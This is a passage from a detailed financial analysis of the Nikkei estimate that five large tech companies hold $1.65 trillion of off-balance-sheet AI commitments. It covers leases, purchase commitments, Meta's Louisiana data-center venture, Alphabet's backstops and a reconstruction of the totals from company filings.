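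When prices or quantities vary, the disclosed amount is usually the least the company will have to pay. Amazon counts only the minimums or termination penalties for such obligations, and it counts nothing for energy contracts that depend on actual generation and have no minimum volume. A company that agreed to buy everything a wind farm produces for 15 years, for example, could be bound by the contract and still report no amount for it, because the farm's future output is unknown. Amazon does count renewals of media contracts if only the content provider can decide whether to renew and the amount is fixed or has a minimum.

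Alphabet has also given guarantees to support some of its energy partners' purchases of equipment that takes a long time to make. It could have to pay up to $9 billion, and might receive some assets in return. It lists this sum separately from its purchase commitments because it would pay only if something went wrong.

The legal terms are also an imperfect guide to whether a company would cancel. Under ASC 440, a contract can count as noncancelable even if the buyer can leave with the seller's permission, and a supplier might well give permission to a customer whose next order it wants. But a company that is short of computing power is unlikely to cancel an order for scarce chips, even if the contract allows it.

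## Data centers owned by separate companies

When a technology company leases a data center, someone else has to raise the money to build it. Often that is a special-purpose entity (also called a special-purpose vehicle), a separate company set up to own and finance one project. Much of the coverage of the Nikkei study attributed the whole $1.65 trillion to such entities. The Next Web's *Five tech giants are hiding $1.65tn in AI debt* said the money is "tied up in off-balance-sheet vehicles" like those of Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001. TechRadar also made the comparison with Enron. The Wire was more careful and listed joint ventures alongside chip contracts and leases.

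Yamada described the total differently, as undelivered equipment and leases on data centers that are not yet operating, and Fortune repeated that description. Nikkei did discuss one such entity. *不透明融资增加，美五大科技巨头“隐性债务”达1.65万亿美元* (Ni, 2026), an account of the study for the Chinese newspaper Global Times, mentioned a $27 billion data center in Louisiana of which Meta owns 20%. But according to Ni, Meta's long-term lease on the site is what adds to the company's hidden debt.

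The numbers are also evidence against the claim. Meta's unopened leases and purchase commitments already add up to the $420 billion that Nikkei gave for the company, so that figure cannot also include $27 billion of bonds. According to Fudzilla's *Big Tech hiding AI debt* (2025), technology companies had moved more than $120 billion of data center spending into separate entities by December 2025. That is only about 7% of $1.65 trillion, and some of it belongs to xAI and CoreWeave, which Nikkei did not study.

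### When a company has to consolidate

Consolidation means including another entity's assets and debts in one's own accounts. Normally a company consolidates any business in which it holds a majority of the votes. This rule works poorly for some special-purpose entities, because contracts settle most decisions in advance and the owners may have put in very little money. US GAAP classifies these as variable interest entities (VIEs) and has a separate test for them. An entity is a VIE if, for example, its owners' equity is too small to finance it without further support, or if the owners lack real power over it.

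A company must consolidate a VIE if it meets both of these conditions:

- It has the power to direct the activities that most significantly affect the entity's economic performance.
- It has to absorb losses, or has a right to receive benefits, that could be significant to the entity.

A company that meets both conditions is the "primary beneficiary". The test sets no minimum shareholding, so a company with a small stake may have to consolidate. A company that would bear most of the losses may not have to if somebody else makes the important decisions.

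In March 2026, Alphabet bought Intersect, a renewable energy developer, for $5.9 billion. Intersect is a variable interest entity, and Alphabet judged itself the primary beneficiary, so it added $5.1 billion of property and equipment and $1.2 billion of debt to its balance sheet. That same month, Alphabet agreed to put GFiber, its broadband business, into a new entity and keep 49.99%. Alphabet expects to stop consolidating GFiber when that deal closes because it will no longer be the primary beneficiary.

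### Who paid for Meta's Louisiana campus

In October 2025 Meta (2025) announced a joint venture with funds run by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm known for private lending. The venture owns Hyperion, a data center campus under construction in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Blue Owl's funds hold 80% and Meta 20%, and each side agreed to pay its share of about $27 billion in development costs for the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network infrastructure. These costs don't include servers, so Meta presumably pays for them separately. The campus has since grown, and Deutscher (2026) reported in July that Meta had raised its investment in it to more than $50 billion.

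Meta contributed land and half-finished buildings. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion. If there were no other contributions, the 80/20 split implies that the land and buildings were worth about $4.75 billion. After the payout, Meta's stake would have been $1.75 billion, or 20% of a venture worth $8.75 billion. Meta recorded its stake at $1.83 billion at the end of 2025.

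Beignet Investor, a holding company on Blue Owl's side of the deal, sold $27.3 billion of bonds to finance most of the project, according to Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal and The Information. Neither Meta nor, strictly speaking, the venture issued the bonds. The buyers included PIMCO, a large bond investor. Blue Owl's 80% share of the development costs is $21.6 billion, less than the bonds raised, so some of the money probably pays interest until the rent begins. Bloomberg Law's *Meta, xAI Spread Risks of AI Splurge With Off-Balance-Sheet Debt* (2025) put the whole deal at $30 billion, the largest private capital transaction on record. Meta had secured about $60 billion for data centers that month, and half of it would never appear on its balance sheet as debt.

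### A four-year lease and a 16-year guarantee

Meta will rent the entire campus. In its 10-Q for March 2026, Meta (2026) disclosed that the leases begin in 2029 and commit it to about $12.31 billion of rent, or roughly $3.1 billion a year. Each lease obliges Meta to pay rent for four years and gives it the option to extend the term to as many as 20. City AM's *Big Tech buries billions in AI debt as bubble fears mount* incorrectly described this as a commitment to decades of payments.

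Four years of rent would cover less than half of what Beignet Investor borrowed. The bonds run for about 24 years, according to The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026). They therefore fall due around 2049, about when Meta's last possible lease extension would end. Few investors would lend for that long if the only tenant could leave in 2033 and owe nothing more.

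Meta therefore also gave the venture a residual value guarantee. It covers the first 16 years of operations and has a total threshold of about $28 billion, which declines over time. If Meta ends a lease or decides not to renew it, and certain other conditions are met, Meta may have to pay any shortfall between the property's value at that time and the threshold. Suppose the threshold has fallen to $24 billion when Meta leaves the whole campus. If the campus is then worth $15 billion, Meta could owe up to $9 billion. If it is worth $25 billion, Meta owes nothing under the guarantee.

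The arrangement lets Meta leave, but the guarantee makes leaving expensive if data centers have lost their value. City AM reported that Meta is paying roughly $6.5 billion in extra financing costs to keep the borrowing off its balance sheet. Some of that money presumably also pays for the right to leave.

Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it considers a payment "not probable". In 2025 it called the contracts operating leases, but that classification is not obvious because any value the tenant guarantees counts toward one of the conditions for a finance lease. The formal classification happens only when the leases begin.

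### Why Meta does not consolidate the venture

Meta could clearly lose a significant amount. It put its maximum exposure to the venture at $45.99 billion at the end of March 2026, far more than the campus was expected to cost. This worst case assumes Meta pays all of the initial rent and its share of construction costs, loses its investment, and then pays the full guarantee because the campus is worthless. Whether Meta must consolidate the venture therefore depends on who has power over the activities that matter most.

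Meta manages the construction and the property and decides whether to renew its own leases. If those activities mattered most, it would probably have to consolidate. But Meta concluded that the most significant decisions are about "remarketing" the campus, which includes negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties. It does not control those decisions, so it does not consider itself the primary beneficiary.

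There is a reasonable case for this. The buildings should last much longer than four years, and once Meta has signed, its rent for those years is largely settled. The owners' earnings over the life of the campus could therefore depend mostly on what they can get for it afterwards. But Meta may stay for all 20 years, and nobody would then have to find another tenant. In that case, the venture's results would depend on how well Meta built the campus and on its decisions to renew. Critics of the treatment, as Wallstreetcn summarized them, also point out that Meta knows how to run data centers and Blue Owl is a financial firm.

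Meta's two judgments are also in some tension. Meta considers its own departure a real enough possibility for reletting to matter most, but considers a payment under the guarantee improbable. Both judgments can be right, for instance if Meta left when other companies badly wanted the space. But a slump in demand for AI computing would give Meta a reason to leave just when the campus was hardest to relet.

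Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young, accepted the conclusion but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for the most difficult judgments in an audit, and called the judgment "particularly challenging". The Bloomberg Law article *Big Tech AI Spree Revives Accounting Devices That Toppled Enron* (Iacone, 2026) described consolidation as one of the hardest judgment calls in accounting. In January 2026, four Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren, asked the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators, to investigate AI-related debt, citing the Meta deal as a typical example.

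A different conclusion would have put the campus on Meta's balance sheet. Meta would have had to add the bonds only if it also consolidated Beignet Investor, a separate company. That would have increased Meta's long-term debt of $58.75 billion by $27.3 billion, or almost half.

### Which parts could be in Nikkei's count

| Part of the Louisiana deal | Amount | On Meta's balance sheet at March 31, 2026 | In a sum of unopened leases and purchase commitments |
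|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's 20% stake | $2.37 billion | Yes, as an investment | No |
| Rent for the first four years | $12.31 billion | No | Yes |
| Rent if Meta extends the leases | Not disclosed | No | No |
| Construction costs Meta has still to fund | About $3.3 billion | No | Probably not |
| Guarantee of the campus's value | Up to about $28 billion | No | No |
| Beignet Investor's bonds | $27.3 billion | No | No |

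(The $3.3 billion is what remains of Meta's maximum exposure after subtracting the other three parts of it.)

Meta's rent is less than 1% of Nikkei's total. Adding the bonds would count some of the same money twice, because the venture will use the rent to pay the bondholders. The guarantee would be a better addition, but only as a maximum.

On July 28, 2026, a week after the Nikkei study, Meta (2026) announced a venture of the same design with the investment firm BlackRock for a campus in El Paso, Texas. The campus will cost about $14 billion to develop. BlackRock's funds will own 80% of the venture and raise $12.5 billion of debt. The leases again last four years and can run for up to 20, and Meta's guarantee has a threshold of about $13 billion. If Nikkei repeated its count after the signing, it would probably include the rent but not the debt.

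### Guarantees and backstops

A company can take on a large risk in a data center without renting it or buying anything from it. Alphabet has promised to cover certain data center payments if other companies, which it does not name, default on them. It can take over the "underlying leases" after a default, which suggests that most of the payments are rent. This kind of promise, called a backstop, helps a tenant with a weak credit record because the landlord's lenders can rely on Alphabet instead.

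At the end of March 2026, Alphabet could have owed up to $28.4 billion under these backstops, up from $16.9 billion three months earlier. In April it agreed to about $15.3 billion more. The backstops last up to 15 years, and the maximum falls as the other companies make their payments. After a default, Alphabet could use the space itself or sublet it, and in some circumstances it can pay a fee to end the backstop.

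Alphabet accounts for the backstops as credit derivatives, so they are on its balance sheet at fair value, which was only $339 million, or about 1.2% of the maximum. The small figure is reasonable if defaults are unlikely and Alphabet could use the buildings. It would rise quickly if several AI companies ran into trouble at once, which is also when Alphabet would find it hardest to sublet the buildings.

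Alphabet's $9.0 billion of guarantees for its energy partners' equipment are similar but have much shorter terms. At the end of March, none ran beyond August 2026. Alphabet did not consider their fair value material.

Alphabet's unopened leases and purchase commitments include none of these maximums, so a count based on those two figures omits them. It also omits $40.7 billion that Alphabet has agreed to invest in VIEs it does not consolidate, of which $30 billion depends on one private company reaching operational and financial milestones by 2030. Meta has a comparable obligation to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years, though the obligation may shrink if the provider can sell the capacity to others. Meta lists this obligation separately from its other purchase commitments, and the count matches Nikkei's figure for Meta only if the obligation is excluded.

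Alphabet's ordinary lease totals include its leases with data center entities. A total of lease and purchase commitments therefore includes what the companies have firmly agreed to pay these entities, but omits most of what they would owe if a project failed.

### What the BIS called "shadow borrowing"

In its March 2026 analysis, the BIS distinguished borrowing by the technology companies from borrowing by separate entities. The companies issued more than $100 billion of their own bonds in 2025, mostly with maturities of more than five years. The price of insuring their debt against default rose, especially for companies with lower credit ratings.

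The BIS then described a structure very similar to Meta's. A separate entity buys or develops a data center, raises equity from several investors and borrows the rest from private lenders. The technology company usually holds a minority stake, signs a long lease or agrees to buy computing capacity, and may add guarantees. Most of the debt stays off the technology company's balance sheet.

In the analysis, "shadow borrowing" means obligations "economically akin to debt" that are largely outside corporate balance sheets. Ni accurately reports that BIS economists used the phrase for raising money from institutional investors without adding to recorded debt. But the phrase refers to these financing structures. The BIS did not apply it to ordinary server orders, and it gave no estimate close to $1.65 trillion. It also printed a disclaimer that the views were the writers' and not necessarily its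 own.

Nikkei's count overlaps with shadow borrowing. Both include rent and capacity contracts with such entities, and Meta's purchase commitments include a lot of cloud capacity from other companies, some of which may have borrowed in this way. The Next Web's claim is therefore partly right about where some of the payments will go, but the total excludes the entities' own debt.

The BIS was mainly concerned about how losses could spread. Private credit funds and insurers hold much of the debt, and banks provide the entities with funding lines. An entity might struggle to refinance, private lenders might reduce their lending, or a technology company might suddenly have to pay on a guarantee.

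### How far the Enron comparison holds

Enron used separate entities to keep hundreds of millions of dollars of debt out of its accounts, as Iacone recounted. Under the rules of the time, a company could often avoid consolidating a special-purpose entity if independent investors supplied equity worth at least 3% of its assets. Chewco, one of Enron's entities, did not meet that standard, and Enron had to restate several years of accounts shortly before it went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran and profited from other partnerships that did business with the company. Enron also tried to protect its investments against losses through entities backed by its own shares, so the protection failed when the share price fell.

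In 2003, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the FASB replaced the 3% test with Interpretation No. 46, which generally required whoever bore most of a VIE's expected losses to consolidate it. In 2009, after banks had suffered heavy losses connected with off-balance-sheet entities, the FASB changed the test again to put more weight on power over the entity. Meta applied the 2009 version. Its guarantee might have counted for more under the 2003 rule, which was based mainly on who would bear the losses.

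Such entities were already legal in Enron's day, although The Next Web wrote that tighter rules and fuller disclosure now make them legal. It also quoted a more accurate remark that the analyst Gil Luria made to Bloomberg Law, that "Enron's crime was hiding them". Meta has published its stake, the rent, the guarantee and its maximum loss, and its auditor drew attention to the most disputed judgment. Blue Owl's funds are outside investors with billions of dollars at risk, and the venture owns a real campus that other companies might want to rent.

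The comparison works better when it is about structure. A company can still keep an entity's debt out of its accounts while promising to absorb some of its losses, and whether it can do so depends on a technical test whose outcome might be reversed by a small change in the facts. Tom Selling, an accounting consultant, asked Iacone what would happen if one of these companies was "a house of cards" propped up by this accounting. Disclosure makes that easier to detect, but it does not reduce what the companies would owe under the guarantees.

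The comparison with Enron also doesn't fit Nikkei's total, which appears to consist almost entirely of the routine leases and purchase commitments that the SEC left out of its post-Enron definition of an "off-balance sheet arrangement".

The Straits Times instead compared these arrangements with those before the 2008 crisis, when banks set up off-balance-sheet entities that bought long-term assets with short-term borrowing. When lenders stopped renewing the loans, some banks took the assets back. The Louisiana project is less exposed to that danger because its bonds last for about 24 years. But the Financial Times warned, according to Korea Economic Daily's *Another AI bubble theory*, that it is unclear who would bear the losses on such projects if demand for AI disappoints. The Louisiana terms partly settle this question. Until about 2045, Meta may have to make up the difference if the campus's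 value falls below the declining threshold. The venture's owners would bear any remaining losses, followed by the bondholders if the owners' equity ran out.

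## Rebuilding the $1.65 trillion from company filings

If Nikkei left out the debts of separate data center companies, nearly all of its total has to come from leases that haven't started yet and purchase commitments. Leung reached $1.6507 trillion by adding $821.4 billion of these leases to $829.2 billion of purchase and construction commitments. Leung works for Finterm, which sells financial software, and took the data from Finterm's own tool, so the numbers are worth checking against the filings. The filings support most of them, but not about $100 billion of the purchase commitments.

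| Company | Uncommenced leases | Purchase commitments | Sum | Reporting date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $75.6 billion | $232.7 billion | $308.3 billion | March 31, 2026 |
| Amazon | $106.3 billion | $103.8 billion | $210.1 billion | March 31, 2026 |
| Meta | $182.9 billion | $237.7 billion | $420.6 billion | March 31, 2026 |
| Microsoft | $196.6 billion | $142.1 billion | $338.7 billion | Leases March 31, 2026; purchases June 30, 2025 |
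| Oracle | About $260.0 billion | About $13.3 billion | $273.3 billion | May 31, 2026 |
| Total | $821.4 billion | $729.6 billion | $1,551.0 billion | |

(Alphabet, Amazon and Meta disclosed their figures in their 10-Qs. Microsoft's figures come from Leung and Oracle's sum from Yamada. The split of Oracle's sum is a calculation.)

The three companies with figures straight from their 10-Qs account for $939 billion, or about 61% of the rebuilt total.

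### Alphabet and Meta

Alphabet relies less on leasing than the other four companies. Purchases make up three-quarters of its commitments, and its leases that have not yet begun, mostly on data centers, total only $75.6 billion. These leases start between 2026 and 2031, and most run for one to 25 years. Alphabet paid $634 million toward such leases in the first quarter, so its accounts already included a small part of these deals.

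Meta provides the best evidence that Nikkei added leases and purchases, because Yamada gave a separate figure for the company. In its note on *Commitments and Contingencies*, Meta disclosed $182.88 billion of uncommenced leases and $237.67 billion of non-cancelable contractual commitments. These add up to $420.55 billion, which matches Yamada's "about $420 billion". The match also indicates that Nikkei excluded commitments made after the quarter ended. In the same note, Meta disclosed about $24 billion of additional infrastructure contracts signed in April, which would have raised its total to about $445 billion.

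Meta and Alphabet report nearly equal purchase commitments, but Alphabet's figure excludes contracts with a year or less to run, which Meta's includes. Alphabet's figure would be higher on Meta's definition.

About 38% of Meta's purchase commitments fall due by the end of 2027: $42.25 billion in the last nine months of 2026 and $47.65 billion in 2027. One multi-year purchase agreement requires Meta to set aside $5 billion of money market funds until it meets its obligations. Those funds are on its balance sheet, but Meta can't use them for anything else.

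These commitments are not a forecast of what Meta will spend. As Leung points out, the $1.65 trillion includes no voluntary spending plans. Meta expected capital expenditures of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026, according to AlphaSense's *Meta Platforms Inc Earnings*, a summary of its results for the September quarter. That is more than three times the $42.25 billion it had committed in March to pay during the rest of the year. (The two figures cover different things. The forecast includes money Meta had already spent by March, and the commitments include cloud services, which normally count as operating costs.)

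The combined total may also count some computing capacity twice. Meta's purchase commitments are mostly for cloud capacity from other companies and for servers, data centers and network equipment. If one of its cloud suppliers is also among the five, the total could include both Meta's commitment to pay for the capacity and the supplier's commitment to rent a building or buy chips to provide it. Each company would still owe the money it committed, but both commitments would be for the same capacity.

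### Amazon

Amazon's commitments are easier to check than the other companies' because it publishes a table of them every quarter and splits the payments by year. At the end of March it had $106.3 billion of leases that had not yet started and $103.8 billion of unconditional purchase obligations.

| Payments due | Uncommenced leases | Purchase obligations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to December 2026 | $5.1 billion | $19.1 billion | $24.3 billion |
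| 2027 | $9.6 billion | $15.8 billion | $25.4 billion |
| 2028 to 2030 | $21.8 billion | $23.1 billion | $44.9 billion |
| After 2030 | $69.8 billion | $45.7 billion | $115.5 billion |
| Total | $106.3 billion | $103.8 billion | $210.1 billion |

More than half of the money is therefore not due until 2031 or later. For the leases alone the share is about two-thirds.

Three months earlier, Amazon had listed $96.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun and $84.8 billion of purchase obligations in the note on *Commitments and Contingencies* in its 2025 accounts. The leases grew by 10% in one quarter and the purchase obligations by 22%, a combined increase of $29 billion. Amazon's new purchase commitments exceeded the net increase in purchase obligations, because deliveries of earlier orders reduced the total.

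This method leaves out some of Amazon's commitments. Amazon lists $18.8 billion of "other commitments" in the same table, including rent on some buildings that developers are constructing for it. In another note, it disclosed an agreement to buy a further $35 billion of OpenAI's preferred stock. Amazon can choose when to buy the shares, but must buy any that remain once OpenAI meets certain milestones or goes public, subject to conditions. After the quarter ended, Amazon also agreed to make up to $20 billion available to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity to it.

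Some electricity contracts may also be missing. Amazon treats certain energy contracts as derivatives because it may settle them in cash when it uses less power than it committed to buy. These contracts cover about 200 million megawatt-hours, with an average of 15 years left. Amazon records changes in their market value on its balance sheet, but its purchase obligations row covers only agreements not reflected there. At an illustrative price of $50 per megawatt-hour, the electricity would cost $10 billion.

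### Microsoft's mixed dates

Leung used an older figure for Microsoft's purchases than for its leases, probably because Microsoft publishes a full table of obligations only once a year. In its March 10-Q, the company tells readers to read management's discussion together with the 10-K for June 2025.

The nine-month gap matters because Microsoft was signing contracts quickly. Its uncommenced leases stood at $92.7 billion at the end of June 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and more than doubled by March 2026. If Leung had used June 2025 figures for both categories, Microsoft's total would have been $234.8 billion, or $104 billion less.

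Using March 2026 figures throughout would probably have given a higher sum than $338.7 billion. The old purchase figure leaves out everything Microsoft ordered in the following nine months, but it includes equipment that suppliers have since delivered, some of which Microsoft will have paid for. New orders have most likely outweighed deliveries during such a rapid expansion. As an illustration, purchase commitments would have reached about $300 billion by March if they had grown at the same rate as leases, though Microsoft could have signed far more leases than equipment orders.

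### How Oracle's total splits

Yamada gave Oracle's hidden debt as $273.3 billion without dividing it into leases and purchases, but the split can be estimated from Leung's lease total of $821.4 billion for the five companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together had $561.4 billion of uncommenced leases, which leaves $260.0 billion for Oracle. The remaining $13.3 billion of Yamada's figure would be purchase commitments.

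On this estimate, leases make up about 95% of Oracle's commitments, compared with 25% of Alphabet's. That fits Oracle's reliance on outside operators for Stargate, and it means a far larger share of Oracle's total will become lasting lease liabilities.

Oracle's lease figure is the remainder, so any mistake in Leung's lease total or in the Microsoft figure would end up in Oracle's row. The table's lease column therefore adds up to Leung's total automatically, and the match is not evidence that the total is right. Moody's count of $662 billion in uncommenced leases at the same five companies at the end of 2025, reported by Fortune, gives the total some support. A rise to $821.4 billion over the next three to five months would be fast, but Microsoft's leases alone grew by more than $100 billion in nine months.

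### A gap of about $100 billion

The purchase commitments in the table add up to $729.6 billion, while Leung had $829.2 billion. The difference appears to lie in Amazon's figure. Subtracting the sums for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle from Leung's overall total of $1,650.7 billion leaves $309.8 billion for Amazon. Of that, $106.3 billion is leases, so about $203.5 billion is purchase commitments, almost twice the $103.8 billion that Amazon disclosed.

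Timing cannot explain this. Amazon's purchase obligations were lower at the end of 2025, and its combined commitments rose by 16% in three months, when they would have had to rise by 71% to reach $309.8 billion.

The $203.5 billion figure appears in a different row of Amazon's table, which lists the principal and interest due on its long-term debt. That total was $108.2 billion three months earlier. It nearly doubled because Amazon sold about $54 billion of bonds in March, some of which mature in 2076. Leung may therefore have mistakenly counted Amazon's debt payments instead of its purchase obligations.

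If so, the $1.6507 trillion is about $100 billion too high, and part of it is ordinary debt. Of the $203.5 billion, $122.6 billion is principal, which Amazon already records as a liability. The other $81 billion or so is interest for future years. Anyone comparing the total with the liabilities on the five balance sheets would then count the principal in both figures.

This explanation rests on subtraction and assumes that Leung used Yamada's figure for Oracle. Leung might instead have included about $113 billion of purchase commitments for Oracle, which would also close the gap, but Oracle's sum would then be about $373 billion, not the $273.3 billion that Nikkei published. The match with Amazon's debt row could also be a coincidence, although the figures agree to within about $0.1 billion.

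### What Nikkei may have estimated

A mistake in Leung's sum would not explain how Nikkei reached $1.65 trillion two days earlier. Nikkei could have made the same mistake or reached a similar number in another way. The estimates that Yamada mentioned probably included Microsoft's purchase commitments, the only figure in the table that was badly out of date.

Subtracting the disclosed sums for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta and Nikkei's figure for Oracle from $1.65 trillion leaves about $438 billion for Microsoft. Microsoft had $196.6 billion of leases, so the estimate of its purchase commitments would have been about $241 billion. That is 70% more than in June 2025, which is plausible because Microsoft's leases grew by 112% over the same nine months.

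Nikkei's total could therefore be reasonable even if Leung's version contains an error. Leung's match with the headline is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Nikkei rounded its total to the nearest $10 billion and someone who tries several combinations of figures has a fair chance of finding one that fits. The match for Meta is more convincing because it uses only two figures, both from the same note in Meta's filing.

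The evidence suggests that Nikkei added together purchase commitments and leases that had not yet started. The latest figures available for each company in July total about $1.55 trillion. The remaining $100 billion or so is either an allowance for Microsoft's newer orders or an error.

### Whether the commitments grew eightfold

Leung tested Yamada's claim of eightfold growth in four years by adding up the same categories for the companies' 2022 financial years, which gave $206.3 billion. Nikkei Asia's total of $1,650.7 billion is 8.00 times that figure. The rebuilt total of $1,551 billion is 7.5 times as large, so the claim is still roughly right.

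The period was shorter than four years for most of the companies, however, because their 2022 financial years ended on different dates.

| Company | End of financial year 2022 | Date of the later figure | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | May 2022 | May 2026 | 4 |
| Microsoft, leases | June 2022 | March 2026 | 3¾ |
| Microsoft, purchases | June 2022 | June 2025 | 3 |
| Alphabet, Amazon and Meta | December 2022 | March 2026 | 3¼ |

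An eightfold increase is three doublings, which is one every 16 months over four years, or one every 13 months over three and a quarter years. If Nikkei used Leung's starting dates, its "four years" understates how fast the commitments grew. If it went back a full four years for every company, its starting total was probably different from Leung's, and it would be partly luck that both found an eightfold increase.

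Leung's 2022 sum, the base of the ratio, may also have included Amazon's bond payments instead of its purchase obligations. If so, correcting both years could raise or lower the ratio, depending on how large each item was in 2022.

Oracle's commitments grew much faster than those of the other four companies. Yamada put Oracle's increase at more than 30-fold, so its commitments started at less than about $9.1 billion. The other four companies' combined total rose from at least $197 billion to $1,278 billion, at most about 6.5 times its starting level. Oracle's share of the five-company total rose from under 5% to about 18%.

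Much of this growth is recent, so a smooth curve from 2022 to 2026 would hide how much the companies signed in the last year. Microsoft had less than half as many uncommenced leases in June 2025 as in March 2026, and Amazon added $29 billion of leases and purchases in a single quarter.

### The total after later filings

The July total went out of date about when Yamada had expected. After Alphabet filed its report for the June quarter, Leung raised the five-company total to $2.14 trillion. Since only Alphabet's figures had changed, its commitments must have risen by about $490 billion, from $308 billion to roughly $798 billion. The Amazon problem doesn't affect this calculation, because both of Leung's totals include the same Amazon figure. Alphabet spent $35.7 billion on property and equipment in the first quarter of 2026, so the increase alone equals more than three years of spending at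 that rate.

Microsoft's next filing showed $329.1 billion of uncommenced leases at the end of June 2026, BTW Media reported. That was a net increase of $236.4 billion over the financial year. Based on Leung's March figure, $132.5 billion of the increase, or 56%, came in the last three months.

Meta's commitments also rose sharply. BTW Media analyzed a later Meta filing and put the company's lease commitments at about $279 billion and its non-cancelable contractual commitments at $349.31 billion. The total is about $628 billion, roughly 50% more than in March. The $24 billion of contracts from April accounts for only a small part of the $208 billion increase.

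| Company | Sum in the rebuilt July count | Sum with later figures | Basis for the later sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $308.3 billion | About $798 billion | June 2026, calculated from Leung's new total |
| Amazon | $210.1 billion | $210.1 billion | March 2026, unchanged |
| Meta | $420.6 billion | About $628 billion | Later 2026 filing |
| Microsoft | $338.7 billion | $471.2 billion | Leases June 2026; purchases still June 2025 |
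| Oracle | $273.3 billion | $273.3 billion | May 2026, unchanged |
| Total | $1,551 billion | About $2,381 billion | |

The same method therefore gives about $2.4 trillion, more than 11 times Leung's figure for 2022. Alphabet has replaced Meta as the company with the largest commitments and accounts for a third of the total.

This total is more likely to be too low than too high. Amazon's commitments were growing by about $29 billion a quarter when it last updated the figures used here, and Microsoft's purchase commitment figure predates most of its recent expansion. Alphabet's purchase commitments reportedly grew to about $924 billion in the September quarter. Adding its $75.6 billion of leases from March would bring Alphabet's sum to about $1 trillion and the five-company total to about $2.6 trillion.

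In August, Morgan Stanley counted roughly $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet AI commitments at seven companies, including the chip designer Nvidia, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). That total is not directly comparable with Nikkei's because it covers two more companies.

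## What the $1.35 trillion figure measures

The $1.35 trillion figure is the smaller of the two numbers compared in Nikkei's headline claim, and it has received much less scrutiny than the larger one. Yamada and Fortune both described it as debt, but Leung found that the balance sheets add up to that sum only if "debt" means total liabilities.

### Adding up the five balance sheets

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft publish a line for total liabilities. Amazon and Oracle don't, but subtracting equity from assets gives the same figure. Amazon had assets of $916.6 billion and equity of $441.9 billion at the end of March 2026, which leaves $474.7 billion of liabilities. Oracle had assets of $261.8 billion and equity of $43.1 billion at the end of May, which leaves $218.7 billion.

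| Company | Total liabilities | Borrowings | Borrowings as a share of liabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $225.2 billion | $79.5 billion | 35% |
| Amazon | $474.7 billion | $122.1 billion | 26% |
| Meta | $151.6 billion | $58.7 billion | 39% |
| Microsoft | $279.9 billion | $40.3 billion | 14% |
| Oracle | $218.7 billion | $129.5 billion | 59% |
| Total | $1,350.0 billion | $430.1 billion | 32% |

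(Oracle's figures are for May 31, 2026, and the others for March 31. The liabilities differ slightly from their total because of rounding.)

The total of $1,350.0 billion is so close to Nikkei's figure that the match is probably not a coincidence. The match also supports the dates used in the rebuilt count of commitments. If Nikkei had used the December balance sheets of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, the total would have been about $1.23 trillion, because Amazon and Alphabet took on many new liabilities in the first quarter.

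### What Alphabet owes besides its bonds

Alphabet publishes enough detail to show what the other two-thirds of its liabilities consist of.

| What Alphabet owed at March 31, 2026 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowings | $79.5 billion | 35% |
| Supplier bills, including equipment already received | $29.7 billion | 13% |
| Recorded leases | $18.4 billion | 8% |
| Income taxes | $16.4 billion | 7% |
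| Fines and legal settlements | $15.6 billion | 7% |
| Pay and benefits for staff | $13.9 billion | 6% |
| Partners' shares of its revenue | $10.2 billion | 5% |
| Customer prepayments | $9.8 billion | 4% |
| Everything else | $31.7 billion | 14% |

Most of these items have nothing to do with raising money. In 2018, for example, Alphabet recorded a charge for a European Commission fine over its Android operating system, and it was still appealing the fine in 2026. Almost no bond investor would count that fine, or the staff's accrued pay, as part of Alphabet's debt.

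Microsoft had $40.3 billion of borrowings and $53.7 billion of unearned revenue, which is money customers have paid for software and cloud services they have yet to receive. Microsoft will settle most of the unearned revenue by providing those services. Its cost of revenue was about 32% of revenue in the March quarter. If the prepaid services cost money to provide at that same rate, meeting the $53.7 billion obligation would cost about $17 billion.

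Amazon is a retailer as well as a cloud company, and its $124.7 billion of accounts payable exceeded its borrowings. Oracle is the only one of the five whose borrowings make up more than half of its liabilities. Its customer prepayments can also resemble loans. During its 2026 financial year, Oracle received $4.6 billion from customers who paid so far in advance that it has to account for interest on the money.

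Total liabilities are also a poor guide to how fast a company is expanding. Between June 2025 and March 2026, Microsoft's total liabilities rose by less than 2% and its borrowings fell by $2.9 billion, while its uncommenced leases more than doubled.

### Borrowings of about $430 billion

Leung put the five companies' borrowings at $430.0 billion. The balance sheets and debt notes show a total of $430.1 billion, and the difference appears to be $152 million that Amazon owed on short-term credit facilities.

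This is the narrowest reasonable definition of debt, and some analysts use a wider one. The Morgan Stanley analysis that Axios reported in August counted both borrowings and recorded leases, which it estimated at $770 billion for seven companies. Commitments were about $3 trillion, or 3.9 times as much.

A similar base for Nikkei's five companies is roughly $700 billion. Amazon recorded $104.9 billion of lease liabilities, Alphabet $18.4 billion, and Meta $28.0 billion for operating leases alone. Microsoft and Oracle had at least $43.4 billion of operating leases between them, and Microsoft owed another $66.6 billion on finance leases at the end of June. Adding these lease liabilities to the borrowings gives about $690 billion, and the total is probably a little higher because the companies include some leases in other lines of the balance sheet.

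### The comparison on each base

| What the commitments are compared with | Amount | Ratio using Nikkei's $1.65 trillion | Ratio using the rebuilt $1.551 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total liabilities | $1,350 billion | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Borrowings and recorded leases | About $700 billion | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Borrowings | $430 billion | 3.8 | 3.6 |

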